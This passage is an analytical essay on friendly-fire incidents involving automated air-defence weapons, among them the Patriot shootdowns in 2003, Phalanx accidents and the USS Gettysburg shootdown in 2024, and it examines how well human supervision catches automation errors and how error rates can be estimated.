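At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Patriot missile hit a Tornado that was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait as the second of a pair. The aircraft was at about 18,000 feet and had just begun its descent. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no answer. The track now met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and they fired.

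Patriot's programmed criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to cover missiles from all over the world, and a jet descending to land could meet them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Broad criteria may make sense for a battery that could deploy anywhere, but in Kuwait they endangered the friendly jets that were constantly coming in to land.

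A correct IFF reply would have prevented the shot. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted code (Mode 4) and an unencrypted one (Mode 1). The battery could send Mode 4 queries, but the Tornado's IFF had a fault. Ground crew had checked it before the engines started, yet the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning, so the airmen had no reason to follow the procedure for aircraft without IFF. The battery also had no Mode 1 codes loaded. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, but if the power failure disabled the whole IFF set, the codes would not have helped.

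The crew had little other information because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They lacked the wider air picture, which the inquiry thought would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado. The Cove, an Australian Army website, adds that the other Tornado had a working IFF. If the crew had known that two friendly jets were coming in together, they might have guessed that the second track was the other jet.

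Accounts of how long the crew had to decide differ widely. The inquiry put it at about a minute. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds, while The Cove gives three minutes between the Tornado's classification and its destruction. These figures may measure different stages. Hawley's comes from a passing remark about ballistic missiles, so the inquiry's is probably more reliable.

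The crew had a minute to decide, much longer than a supervisor would have for each missile in a saturation attack. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Waiting also looked dangerous because the crew believed a missile was heading for their radar.

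US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It found no negligence and blamed the failed transponder for the misidentification. The British explanation is more convincing, because the broad criteria made the aircraft look like a missile, which a silent transponder can't do by itself.

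### The F-16

On 24 March, an F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf fired an anti-radiation missile at a Patriot battery, damaging its radar but hurting nobody. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reports Central Command's explanation that the radar had locked on to the jet. *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces -- Again* (2003) quotes a Washington Post report that the battery had also "prepared to fire", so the pilot may have acted just in time.

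The Defense Science Board instead describes the incident as an attack on a battery "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system". In that account, the pilot misidentified the battery. A Patriot radar routinely tracks the aircraft around it, so a lock-on is weak evidence that the crew were about to fire. Still, pilots had good reason to be nervous a day after the Tornado's loss. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes an account of aircrews who dropped chaff, manoeuvred hard and made "frantic calls" to get Patriots to break their lock.

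### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, Patriot units kept their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a "second look" before any shot.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk* with a second F/A-18. Near Karbala, a Patriot battery reported an Iraqi ballistic missile to its battalion's command centre, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also detected a missile and concluded that the missile was heading towards the battery. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that the matching reports made all three crews "increasingly confident".

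The tactical director, the officer in charge of engagements at the command centre, then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted the batteries to prepare. But they were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and only the launchers' standby setting kept them from firing. Once a launcher was ready, the system engaged the track without any further order. The director either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

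According to Central Command, the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, supports Hawley's account. He was a television reporter who had been embedded with the battery that fired but had left before the shootdown, and he cites unnamed sources who said that the order to ready the launchers "cocked the gun" for an automatic launch. Central Command may have called this an order to launch because it led to a launch.

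It is also unclear what the computer was tracking. Central Command, the Defense Science Board and, in 2007, Hawley all said that Patriot classified the jet itself as a ballistic missile. In 2017, Hawley instead described a false track caused by electromagnetic interference. In this version, the interceptor flew to where the ballistic missile should have been, turned on its seeker and found White's aircraft. An IFF query could hardly have exposed such an error, because no aircraft was at the false track's position to answer.

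The records probably can't show why the batteries fired on friendly aircraft, because none of the battalion's data recorders was working, according to Riggs. The crew could have called up a display of the target's speed, which would have distinguished a jet from a ballistic missile, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked it.

The standby practice failed because nobody had to check the tracks before taking the launchers off standby. A careful officer who thinks a missile is coming will want the launchers ready, but in automatic mode, readying them also allowed the system to fire at every track the computer was prepared to engage, much like turning the key on an Aegis ship.

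### Were the crews simply too trusting?

The battalion that shot down White had good reason to doubt its screens. In Kuwait before the invasion, Riggs saw the symbol of an incoming missile appear in its operations centre. An employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, shouted "Don't shoot!", and the soldiers said afterwards that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks during the deployment. Crews had never seen such tracks before, and the company's trainer couldn't reproduce them for practice. A battery in Jordan had the same problem, but the Army admitted in an internal report that nobody had told certain units in Kuwait.

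According to Riggs's sources, the track on 2 April was persuasive because it didn't resemble the earlier false ones and several batteries were following it. Agreement between radars is good evidence only if they are unlikely to produce the same error at the same time. Patriot radars run similar software, and nearby ones may suffer the same interference, so the same error may have misled all three crews.

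Riggs's sources also describe two occasions when crews refused to fire. Minutes after White's death, the other F/A-18 appeared as a ballistic missile on the screens of a battery about 100 miles to the south. Its officers had orders to launch, but they had more time and waited to examine the flight data. The next day, fifteen ballistic missiles appeared at once on the screen of the battery that had shot down White. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held fire.

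These stories come from one reporter's anonymous sources. If they are true, crews with much the same training could overrule the computer when they had more time or had just seen it make a fatal mistake.

### Two shootdowns in eleven engagements

In 2007, Hawley counted 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the war. Nine were against ballistic missiles, and the other two (18%) were shootdowns of friendly jets. In a 2017 paper, Hawley called all 11 "ballistic missile engagements", which can't be right, since the battery that shot down the Tornado believed it was firing at an anti-radiation missile.

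The Defense Science Board's figures give the same total. The Board counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles, eight successful and one probably successful, and two incidents in which Patriots fired at coalition aircraft. It lists three friendly-fire incidents, but the third is the F-16's attack, in which the Patriot didn't fire. The count leaves out decisions to hold fire. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that crews chose not to fire at another six Iraqi missiles because of where they were expected to land.

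Eleven engagements are too few to give a precise rate. One fewer shootdown would have made it 10%, and one more would have made it 25%. If each engagement had carried the same independent risk, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 52%. Even that range is too precise, because units changed their procedures after the first shootdown, which changed the risk, and the false tracks came in clusters.

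The percentage also depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, which sounds very safe. But there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every Iraqi missile that Patriots engaged, so even a tiny chance of error per sortie could produce a large share of the shots:

41,000 × 1/20,500 = 2 friendly aircraft

2 / (2 + 9) = 18% of engagements

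If Iraq had fired 90 such missiles and nothing else had changed, the same two shootdowns would have been about 2% of the engagements. The 18% is therefore a poor forecast for another war, though it shows how dangerous automatic fire can be where almost everything in the sky is friendly. The Defense Science Board similarly judged that Patriot's largely automatic procedures would suit heavy missile attacks but were "a poor match" for Iraq.

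### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army Research Laboratory sent a team led by Hawley to investigate. The team concluded that the crews had done what the Army had taught them to do, and that the causes of the shootdowns went back years.

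Hawley's warnings in 1992 included a paper on the known problems people have when supervising automation. A senior warrant officer on the Army's investigation later said that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". That claim is hard to check because the laboratory published the paper only after the shootdowns, in *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), and the officer's remark comes from Hawley's own recollection. Hawley claims only that researchers can predict what kinds of error will happen, not when or how often.

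Stronger evidence supports the charge that the Army trusted Patriot without testing whether it should. Trials before 2003 had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified tracks. According to Hawley, the developers didn't fully fix this, and warnings about it didn't reach the crews' training. The developers assumed that operators would catch the mistakes, but nobody tested whether they could.

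The crews' training made this worse. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Soldiers could qualify by performing set procedures well, without dealing with a confusing air picture. Hawley writes that the Army had reduced its crews' training and experience after the 1991 war. It also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

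Patriot's automatic mode was all-or-nothing, so even skilled operators would have had few chances to influence an engagement. Commanders had to improvise a way to intervene using the standby setting, but it failed to prevent the shootdown of another friendly aircraft ten days after the Tornado.

Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. This is a good description of the Tornado shootdown, where a person launched the missile only because the computer showed a missile and the IFF query got no reply, much as an automatic rule would have done. It is less true of the crews that Riggs describes holding fire. Better training might have made the battery's crew wait, but it would not have repaired the Tornado's transponder or connected the battery to headquarters.

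The Defense Science Board gave more weight to those outside failures. It listed poor Mode 4 IFF as the first shortfall and was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem after it had shown up in many exercises. The second was the lack of shared information between Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The third was Patriot's own procedures, displays and software, where the board, like Hawley, wanted more operator control.

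### The case against the tactical director

An Army board of inquiry blamed the tactical director for White's death. It found that he had enough evidence after the launch to abort the missiles, and recommended that a general reprimand him for not doing so. Hawley called this hindsight bias, the habit of treating an outcome as more foreseeable than it was.

The board had a point about the order, since an officer who commands several batteries should know whether readying their launchers will make them fire. But it specifically faulted him for not stopping the engagement afterwards, even though he apparently hadn't meant to start one and three crews had agreed that a missile was coming. Riggs's account suggests that he had only seconds. The criticism is also hard to reconcile with the finding that the Army had trained its crews to too low a standard.

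The reprimand apparently went no further. In December 2004 a Central Command spokeswoman said "no disciplinary action was warranted", according to The Washington Post.

### What the Army changed, and what it didn't

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot units in the field, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission for each engagement. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, and Hawley writes that the decision took Patriot "out of the fight". No more ballistic missiles came, so the new rule was never tested. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

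The Army later replaced the standby practice with a setting called Weapon Safe. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) explains that this setting puts the crew back in the loop, because operators must explicitly consent before the system engages a track. It also separates preparing to fire from agreeing to fire, which the tactical director's order had combined. In *Controlling armed robots*, Hawley wrote that the Army was slowly "backing away" from using Patriot in fully automatic mode.

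Other reforms helped crews check the computer's classifications. The Army tried out a coordination centre, similar to the control room of an Aegis ship, because two people in a van could no longer manage engagements alone. It also added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught soldiers to question the system's labels before accepting them. Hawley thinks the most important change is that the Army now accepts that Patriot can be wrong.

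In a 2006 test of new software, friendly-fire shootdowns and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". A trial of training built around repeated practice on hard cases went well, but the Army bought more training equipment and did little to change its teaching. By 2011 the Pentagon's director of testing had found that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

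In 2017 Hawley reported that training was still not much longer and that soldiers still moved on before they became proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. Hawley had argued for these reforms for decades and was not a neutral judge of them, but the testing director's finding is consistent with this report.

Little public evidence seems to exist on Patriot crews since then. The most useful is *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019), which reports interviews with 29 Patriot soldiers, including trainers and evaluators. Fifteen were operators, with an average of 2.9 years' experience. The soldiers ranked eight problems by how much each could harm a mission, putting an incomplete understanding of the system first and automation bias second to last. Most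 said their training had stressed the danger of automation bias so heavily that they would not simply accept the computer's recommendation to fire.

That may mean the reforms worked, but people are often poor judges of their own biases. Warrant officers who specialised in Patriot worried more about automation bias than other soldiers did, though the groups were too small for a firm comparison. Soldiers also said they had taught themselves much of what they knew about the system, often while deployed. Staying alert was hard to practise at home, where crews rarely did long periods of monitoring. On deployment, they typically worked for 12 to 24 hours at a time.

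## What does the rest of the combat and accident record show?

On 25 February 1991, Iraqi forces fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles at American and British warships off Kuwait. One fell into the sea. An officer aboard the destroyer HMS *Gloucester* decided that the other was a missile, not a returning American jet, and shot it down. During the attack, the battleship USS *Missouri* launched chaff to mislead the missile. A Phalanx aboard the frigate USS *Jarrett* fired at the chaff, and four of its rounds hit *Missouri*.

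A gun in automatic mode selected a wrong target that day, while a person chose correctly. Few other cases allow such a direct comparison, because armed forces seldom publish which mode a weapon was in. The table leaves out the shootdowns of 1988 and 2003 and marks the cases where the mode is not public.

| Case | Weapon | Mode | Who or what chose the target | Could a person have stopped it? | Did anyone? |
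|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong target** | | | | | |
| USS *El Paso* hits USS *Iwo Jima*, 1989 | Phalanx | apparently automatic | the crew chose a drone; the gun fired at it again as it fell | yes, within seconds | no |
| USS *Jarrett* hits USS *Missouri*, 1991 | Phalanx | automatic | the gun | yes, before the burst | no |
| *Yugiri* shoots down a US A-6, 1996 | Phalanx | automatic after an officer's order to fire | the gun | yes, by waiting | no |
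| Lohatla, South Africa, 2007 | 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun | reportedly manual | nobody | no | no |
| Launches at gunfire from Gaza, 2018 | Iron Dome | not public | the computer identified a rocket launch | in about five seconds | no |
| *Hessen* fires at a US drone, 2024 | SM-2 missiles | not public; the crew decided to fire | the crew | yes | no, but both missiles failed |
| USS *Gettysburg* shoots down a US F/A-18, 2024 | Aegis, SM-2 missiles | not public; the captain decided to fire | the crew | yes | not before two missiles had left |
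| **Right target** | | | | | |
| HMS *Gloucester*, 1991 | Sea Dart missiles | an officer decided to fire | the officer | yes | no need |
| USS *Gravely*, 2024 | Phalanx | not public | probably the gun | in a few seconds | no need |

### How an officer recognised a missile

The psychologist Gary Klein, who studies how experienced people make fast decisions, tells the story of *Gloucester* in *Sources of Power* (1998). The officer, Lieutenant Commander Michael Riley, had to tell the Silkworm missile from American A-6 attack jets, which had been flying home over the same waters. The jets looked about as large as a Silkworm on radar, flew about as fast, and often had their IFF switched off. They usually flew higher, but the ship's search radar couldn't measure height. Riley was still sure within seconds that the contact was a missile. The episode lasted about a minute and a half.

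Riley thought he had seen the contact accelerate, but the recordings showed no acceleration. Klein attributes the impression to radar clutter near the coast, which hides a low object for longer than a high one. The missile therefore first became visible further out to sea than a jet would have. Riley had watched many jets cross that coast, so a contact that first appeared that far out seemed to him to be moving unusually fast.

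If Klein is right, a practised operator can use a cue that nobody has written into a rule. Engineers could write this one down now that someone has worked it out, but Riley couldn't have told them about it beforehand, and even afterwards he misidentified his reason.

One correct judgement can't show how reliable such judgements are. Klein chose the case because it had turned out well. An officer who felt equally sure but killed two American airmen would have faced an inquiry instead. The crew of USS *Vincennes* were also confident when they mistook an airliner for an attacking aircraft. Riley had watched the ordinary traffic for some time, which a crew new to an area would not have done.

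According to the Pentagon's account, published in a later study of exposure to depleted uranium ammunition, *Jarrett*'s Phalanx gun was in automatic target-acquisition mode when it fixed on the chaff and fired a burst at it. *Missouri* was two or three miles away, and nobody was hurt. Chaff drifts with the wind, so the gun's minimum-speed test should have excluded it. Perhaps the radar detected the chaff just after launch, while it was still moving fast, but the Pentagon's account doesn't explain why the test didn't exclude it.

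*Jarrett*'s crew had good reason to use automatic mode during a missile attack. The useful decision would have come earlier, when someone could have asked what the gun would do if a nearby ship launched chaff. Once the gun started firing, the crew could only have cut the burst short.

### Phalanx in exercises

In October 1989 USS *El Paso* used its Phalanx against a target drone off the American east coast. The gun hit the drone, but Phalanx still treated the wreckage as a threat as it fell towards the sea, and fired again. Some of the rounds hit the bridge of USS *Iwo Jima*, killing an officer and injuring a petty officer.

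The gun's target was the drone its crew wanted to destroy. But its published criteria cover only the target's speed and path, not whether a ship is beyond it. A supervisor watching for a wrong target would have seen nothing wrong on the screen. To prevent the death, someone had to know where the other ships were and stop the gun after it hit the drone, within the few seconds the wreckage took to fall.

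In June 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific, the Phalanx gun on the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* mistakenly shot down an American A-6 that was towing a target for it to shoot at. The gun had either locked on to the aircraft from the start or followed the tow cable up from the target. Both crew members ejected and survived.

Investigators found that *Yugiri*'s gunnery officer gave the order to fire before the A-6 had left the gun's range. The officer had authorised firing at the towed target, but the order allowed the gun to engage either the target or the aircraft, which were a tow cable's length apart. Phalanx doesn't recognise IFF replies, so it had no way to select the target over the aircraft. The officer could have determined which one the gun fired at by waiting until the A-6 was out of range, without any change to the gun's software.

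In both exercises the crew had plenty of time beforehand and faced no enemy. These accidents are therefore more troubling than *Jarrett*'s in one respect, because the stress of an attack can't explain them. They also suggest a fairly simple remedy, which is to clear the area around an automatic gun before switching it on. A captain can do that in an exercise, but in a battle other ships and aircraft have to be close by.

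### Two cases that people often misread

On 12 October 2007 a twin-barrelled anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured more than a dozen others at Lohatla, a South African army training ground. The gun was reportedly in manual mode when it swung round and fired a burst that lasted a fraction of a second. The South African inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. Early press reports had suggested a computer fault, however, and the accident has since become a standard example of a robot weapon that went out of control.

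If that is right, no software chose those soldiers as a target, and the accident provides little evidence about whether people can supervise automatic target selection. It does show that a fast gun can kill many people before anyone reacts. The cause is less certain than the death toll, because the gun's maker had reason to dispute the finding of a mechanical fault and the army had reason to prefer it to a finding of poor training.

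In March 2018, Iron Dome launched about twenty interceptors at machine-gun fire after its crew had five seconds to decide. The launches hurt nobody. The system's mode is unknown, but this was a clear example of a false track, since the computer predicted that bullets would land on a community as a rocket would. Firing was still sensible for a crew that couldn't check, because a wasted interceptor costs tens of thousands of dollars, while a rocket that lands on a house can kill a family. Firing without checking would be much harder to defend near an airport.

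### USS Gettysburg

Late on 21 December 2024 (UTC), the American cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two SM-2 missiles at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members ejected. The other passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's 152-page investigation.

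The jets looked like missiles because several sources of information had failed at once. The carrier's aircraft had attacked targets in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis had answered with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the Americans expected. Commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to air defence, which surprised *Gettysburg*'s captain, Justin Hodges. Link 16, the data network that shows ships and aircraft where their own side is, was down for about three hours before the jets came back. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that the watch in the ship's control room was changing over at the time, and that the crew had reduced the main radar's coverage because a helicopter was landing. The ship's IFF and the radar of the early-warning aircraft overhead also malfunctioned.

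The jets therefore appeared as "unknown". People in the control room believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, so they concluded that the unknown contacts were anti-ship cruise missiles. The conclusion was reasonable enough given that belief, but the belief was false and nobody checked it. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the people on watch didn't know that the ship's IFF wasn't working, so they took the lack of a friendly reply as evidence that the aircraft weren't friendly.

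No public account gives Aegis's setting, but the investigators treated the shots as the captain's decision, so Aegis did not fire on its own while people watched. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), they found the decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and faulted people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the ship's technology. The Navy relieved Hodges of command in January 2025.

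This is a better example of automation bias than *Vincennes*, whose crew had ignored correct data. It also differs from the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, in which the computer wrongly labeled aircraft as missiles and the crews could at least have questioned the label. The *Gettysburg* crew lacked information, and people find it hard to question the absence of a symbol.

The Navy's explanation is incomplete. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, too little "forceful backup" on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the group. It doesn't mention IFF or Link 16, and The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failure contributed. But the investigation records repeated faults in both systems, and TWZ quotes officials who said that the Navy had since spent over $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis.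 A working IFF set would very probably have marked the jets as friends, so it is hard to see how the IFF faults did not contribute.

The findings on training are still persuasive. *Gettysburg* had sailed with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and a shortage of tankers had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. The ship's crew did not help plan the strike, even though they were responsible for the group's air defence. With better preparation, somebody on watch might have known when the jets were due back.

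Attempts to stop the firing went badly. At 11:25 p.m. the carrier group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the supposed missile should have been. A call came over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." According to the investigation, the group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Both missiles had left within about a minute of each other, so an order at the five-minute mark could not have prevented either launch, though an immediate order might have prevented the second. TWZ reports that crew members ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, so the veto depended on a radio circuit and someone listening to it, as well as on a key or a button.

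### A German frigate and an American drone

In February 2024, the German frigate *Hessen* fired two SM-2 missiles at an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Red Sea. Both missiles failed for technical reasons and fell into the water.

According to the German defence ministry, the drone sent no identification, and *Hessen*'s crew asked allied forces whether it was theirs and fired only after nobody claimed it. The ministry later admitted that the drone was not hostile. The next day *Hessen* shot down two Houthi drones.

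*Hessen*'s crew apparently looked for information outside their own screens, as critics of the Patriot crews had wanted those crews to do. It didn't help, because whoever was flying the drone had not told the European naval mission about it. More time would have helped only if somebody had used it to reach the right American headquarters. Since the drone had no pilot aboard and both missiles failed, the incident caused no deaths and led to no published inquiry comparable to the American one.

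### Why the F-15s lost over Kuwait do not belong in the table

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es. All six airmen ejected and survived. US Central Command said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had fired by mistake, which most readers would take to mean a missile battery. The next day, unnamed sources told Air & Space Forces Magazine that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). In its account of a report to Congress, Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) states that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down all three.

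The case is a useful comparison but not direct evidence about supervision, because a fighter pilot does not supervise an autonomous weapon. The episode destroyed as many friendly aircraft as the Patriot batteries in 2003 and *Gettysburg* did together. A former US Air Force pilot told the magazine that a pilot should first send an IFF query and then, if no friendly reply comes, identify the aircraft by eye. The Kuwaiti pilot had a chance to look at the target, which no Patriot operator has. However, Kuwaiti forces were on edge because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before.

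The United States lost an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 in similar circumstances. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, quotes Central Command's preliminary finding that another American aircraft had targeted it. People misidentify aircraft even when no automatic mode is in use, especially during an attack. Showing that automation makes friendly fire more common would require comparing how often automatic modes make this mistake with how often pilots and gunners do, and that comparison doesn't exist.

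### The successes

USS *Gravely*'s use of Phalanx on 30 January 2024 comes closest to what the gun's designers had in mind. A Houthi cruise missile got past the destroyer's other defences, and American officials told reporters that Phalanx destroyed it about a mile from the ship. At 300 metres a second, the missile was a little over five seconds from impact. Nobody has published the gun's mode, but with so little time it was very likely automatic. If the crew had stopped to examine the track at that point, the ship would have lost its last chance to defend itself. This was probably Phalanx's first interception of a missile in combat at sea, nearly 44 years after the gun was first deployed.

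Ships in the Red Sea mostly fired missiles at longer range. Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, who commanded the US Navy's surface forces, said in January 2025 that its ships had fired 120 SM-2s, 80 SM-6s, about 20 missiles of two other types and 160 shells from their main guns since October 2023. No Houthi missile or drone had hit an American warship by then. That is an impressive defensive record over 15 months, but it includes *Gettysburg* and doesn't show how many of the shots a computer chose.

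The interception rates for Iron Dome are the best known and the most disputed. Israel reported intercepting 421 rockets in the fighting of November 2012, a success rate of 84%, and claimed about 90% in later conflicts. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, studied videos of the 2012 interceptions and estimated the true rate at 10% or lower. He argued that the smoke trails showed most interceptors approaching from the side or from behind, where they were unlikely to destroy a rocket's warhead. Israeli missile engineers replied that smoke trails don't show the last part of an interceptor's flight. Israel has not released the data that would resolve the dispute. The low casualties favour the official figures, but shelters and warning sirens also kept casualties down.

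Even the official interception rate covers only the rockets that Iron Dome tried to intercept, so a rocket that its computer wrongly ignored would not lower the rate. In 2012 militants fired about 1,500 rockets, and the computer let most of them fall on open ground.

Patriot's record in Ukraine is disputed for other reasons. Ukraine said that on 4 May 2023 a Patriot shot down a Kinzhal, an air-launched Russian missile advertised as unstoppable, and that Ukrainian defences destroyed six more on 16 May. The Pentagon confirmed the first interception. Russia denied firing that many missiles and said it had destroyed a Patriot battery, while American officials said the battery had suffered only minor damage.

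Ukraine lost an F-16 during a large Russian air attack in August 2024. Mariana Bezuhla, a Ukrainian member of parliament, said that a Patriot had shot it down, but the air force did not confirm this. The case can't be classified by operating mode or operator veto because the weapon is uncertain.

American sources have counted losses in the 2026 war with Iran more carefully than interceptions, but the loss counts are also unfinished. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* listed 81 American aircraft lost or damaged in an update that reached into September, up from 42 in May. According to Air Force Times, the researchers relied on open sources and had no access to classified damage assessments. Since one side's count of its lost or damaged aircraft can nearly double in a few months, the interception counts that governments announce during a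 war deserve at least as much caution.

### Why interception rates say little about supervision

An interception rate measures how often a weapon destroys the enemy targets it fires at. It doesn't measure how often the weapon fires at friendly aircraft. Suppose two batteries each intercept 90 of 100 missiles, and 1,000 friendly aircraft pass each of them. The first battery fires at none of the aircraft and the second fires at ten. Both have an interception rate of 90%, although the second is more dangerous to friendly aircraft.

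The rate also doesn't count successful vetoes, because they lead to no shot. In Riggs's account, some crews refused to fire at false missile tracks in 2003, which did nothing to improve Patriot's published score. If one of those tracks had been real, their caution would have looked like a failure.

Interception rates can also change sharply for reasons unconnected with the crew. In 2025 the Financial Times reported an analysis of Ukrainian air force figures showing that Ukraine intercepted 37% of Russian ballistic missiles in August and 6% in September. The most likely reason for the drop was that Russia had changed how its missiles manoeuvred at the end of their flight. The figures also include missiles that fell in areas without a Patriot.

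Interception rates do matter to one part of the argument, because a weapon's speed is a poor reason to give up human approval if the weapon hardly ever hits its target. Postol's estimate, if correct, would weaken the case for letting Iron Dome fire by itself. *Gravely*'s single interception strengthens the case for letting Phalanx do so in the last few seconds of an attack.

### How often do these weapons fire at the wrong target?

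Work writes that weapons with autonomous functions have "proven effective, reliable, and safe in combat", citing eight decades of American experience. He gives no error rate. Much of that experience comes from homing torpedoes and guided missiles, for which a person had already chosen the target. Work says that the risk of hitting the wrong thing is higher when the weapon chooses the target, so the record of homing weapons can't show that supervised autonomous weapons are safe.

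The Red Sea allows a rough estimate for American ships. McLane's figures come to about 220 missiles, of which *Gettysburg* fired two at friendly jets. If ships fired one missile at each target, two engagements in 220 were wrongful, or 0.9%. If they fired two at each enemy target, the other 218 missiles went to 109 targets, and the share was

2 / (109 + 2) = 1.8%

The number of Houthi attacks is consistent with this. A chart in the *Gettysburg* investigation, described by Air Force Times, showed more than 200 attempts to engage Navy forces. If the risk in each engagement had been independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1% to 6%. But the two shots came a minute apart and resulted from the same mistaken belief, so they are closer to one error than two, and the real uncertainty is greater.

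An estimate of 1% or 2% is far below Patriot's 18% in 2003. Most of that difference could come from the number of enemy missiles, since the Houthis fired many more at American ships than Iraq fired at Patriot batteries. The estimate excludes *Hessen*'s two missiles. Including them would require adding every shot by European ships too.

More importantly, this is not an error rate for automatic mode, because *Gettysburg*'s captain decided to fire and the Navy hasn't published the modes used for the other missiles. The only publicly known combat firings in automatic mode at sea are *Jarrett*'s burst at the chaff and, probably, *Gravely*'s interception. Two firings, one of them at the wrong target, are too few to calculate an error rate.

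A useful rate would need the number of engagements in each mode and the number of friendly aircraft that came within range while the weapon was ready to fire. Neither number is public for any weapon in the table. Some of these weapons have spent decades at sea almost without firing. Watts and Bode record that Thales had sold 63 Goalkeeper guns by 2018 and that two Dutch ships carried them to the Gulf in 1991, but their entry lists no shots fired in combat. That could mean that the guns tracked thousands of friendly aircraft without firing on them, or that crews seldom switched them to automatic. Only the first would be a reason to trust the gun more.

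Near misses are also absent from the record. The public learned of *Gettysburg*'s second missile because the first had destroyed a jet and forced an inquiry. If both had missed, the episode might have stayed secret or come out only as rumour. Some of it did first come out informally, when someone else posted accounts on social media that aircrew had written for their squadron. Investigators found that the crews were upset because nobody seemed to be fixing the problem. The Navy published its findings almost a year after the shootdown, with many of the conclusions blacked out.

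Other ships may well have come close to firing on friendly aircraft. An official quoted by TWZ said that the IFF problem on *Gettysburg* was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed "across the board". More than 30 American surface warships had taken part in the fighting. If the crews of many of them sometimes couldn't see friendly replies, they must have faced unidentified friendly aircraft more than once, and either worked out what the aircraft were or chose not to shoot. Those cases would be the best examples of supervision that worked, but the Navy has published none of them.

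Very low error rates would be hard to prove even with full records. If each engagement carries the same independent risk p, the chance of n engagements without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below one in a thousand, a navy would need about 3,000 engagements in a row without a wrongful one:

(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The Red Sea fighting produced at most 220 missile engagements in 15 months, and at least two were wrongful. Counting friendly aircraft that pass safely would give much larger numbers, and some of that data should exist. A navy could use recordings like the *Vincennes* tapes to count how often its crews stopped a shot at a friendly aircraft. This would require working recorders, which the Patriot battalion did not have in 2003.

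## How well can people catch an automated weapon's mistakes?

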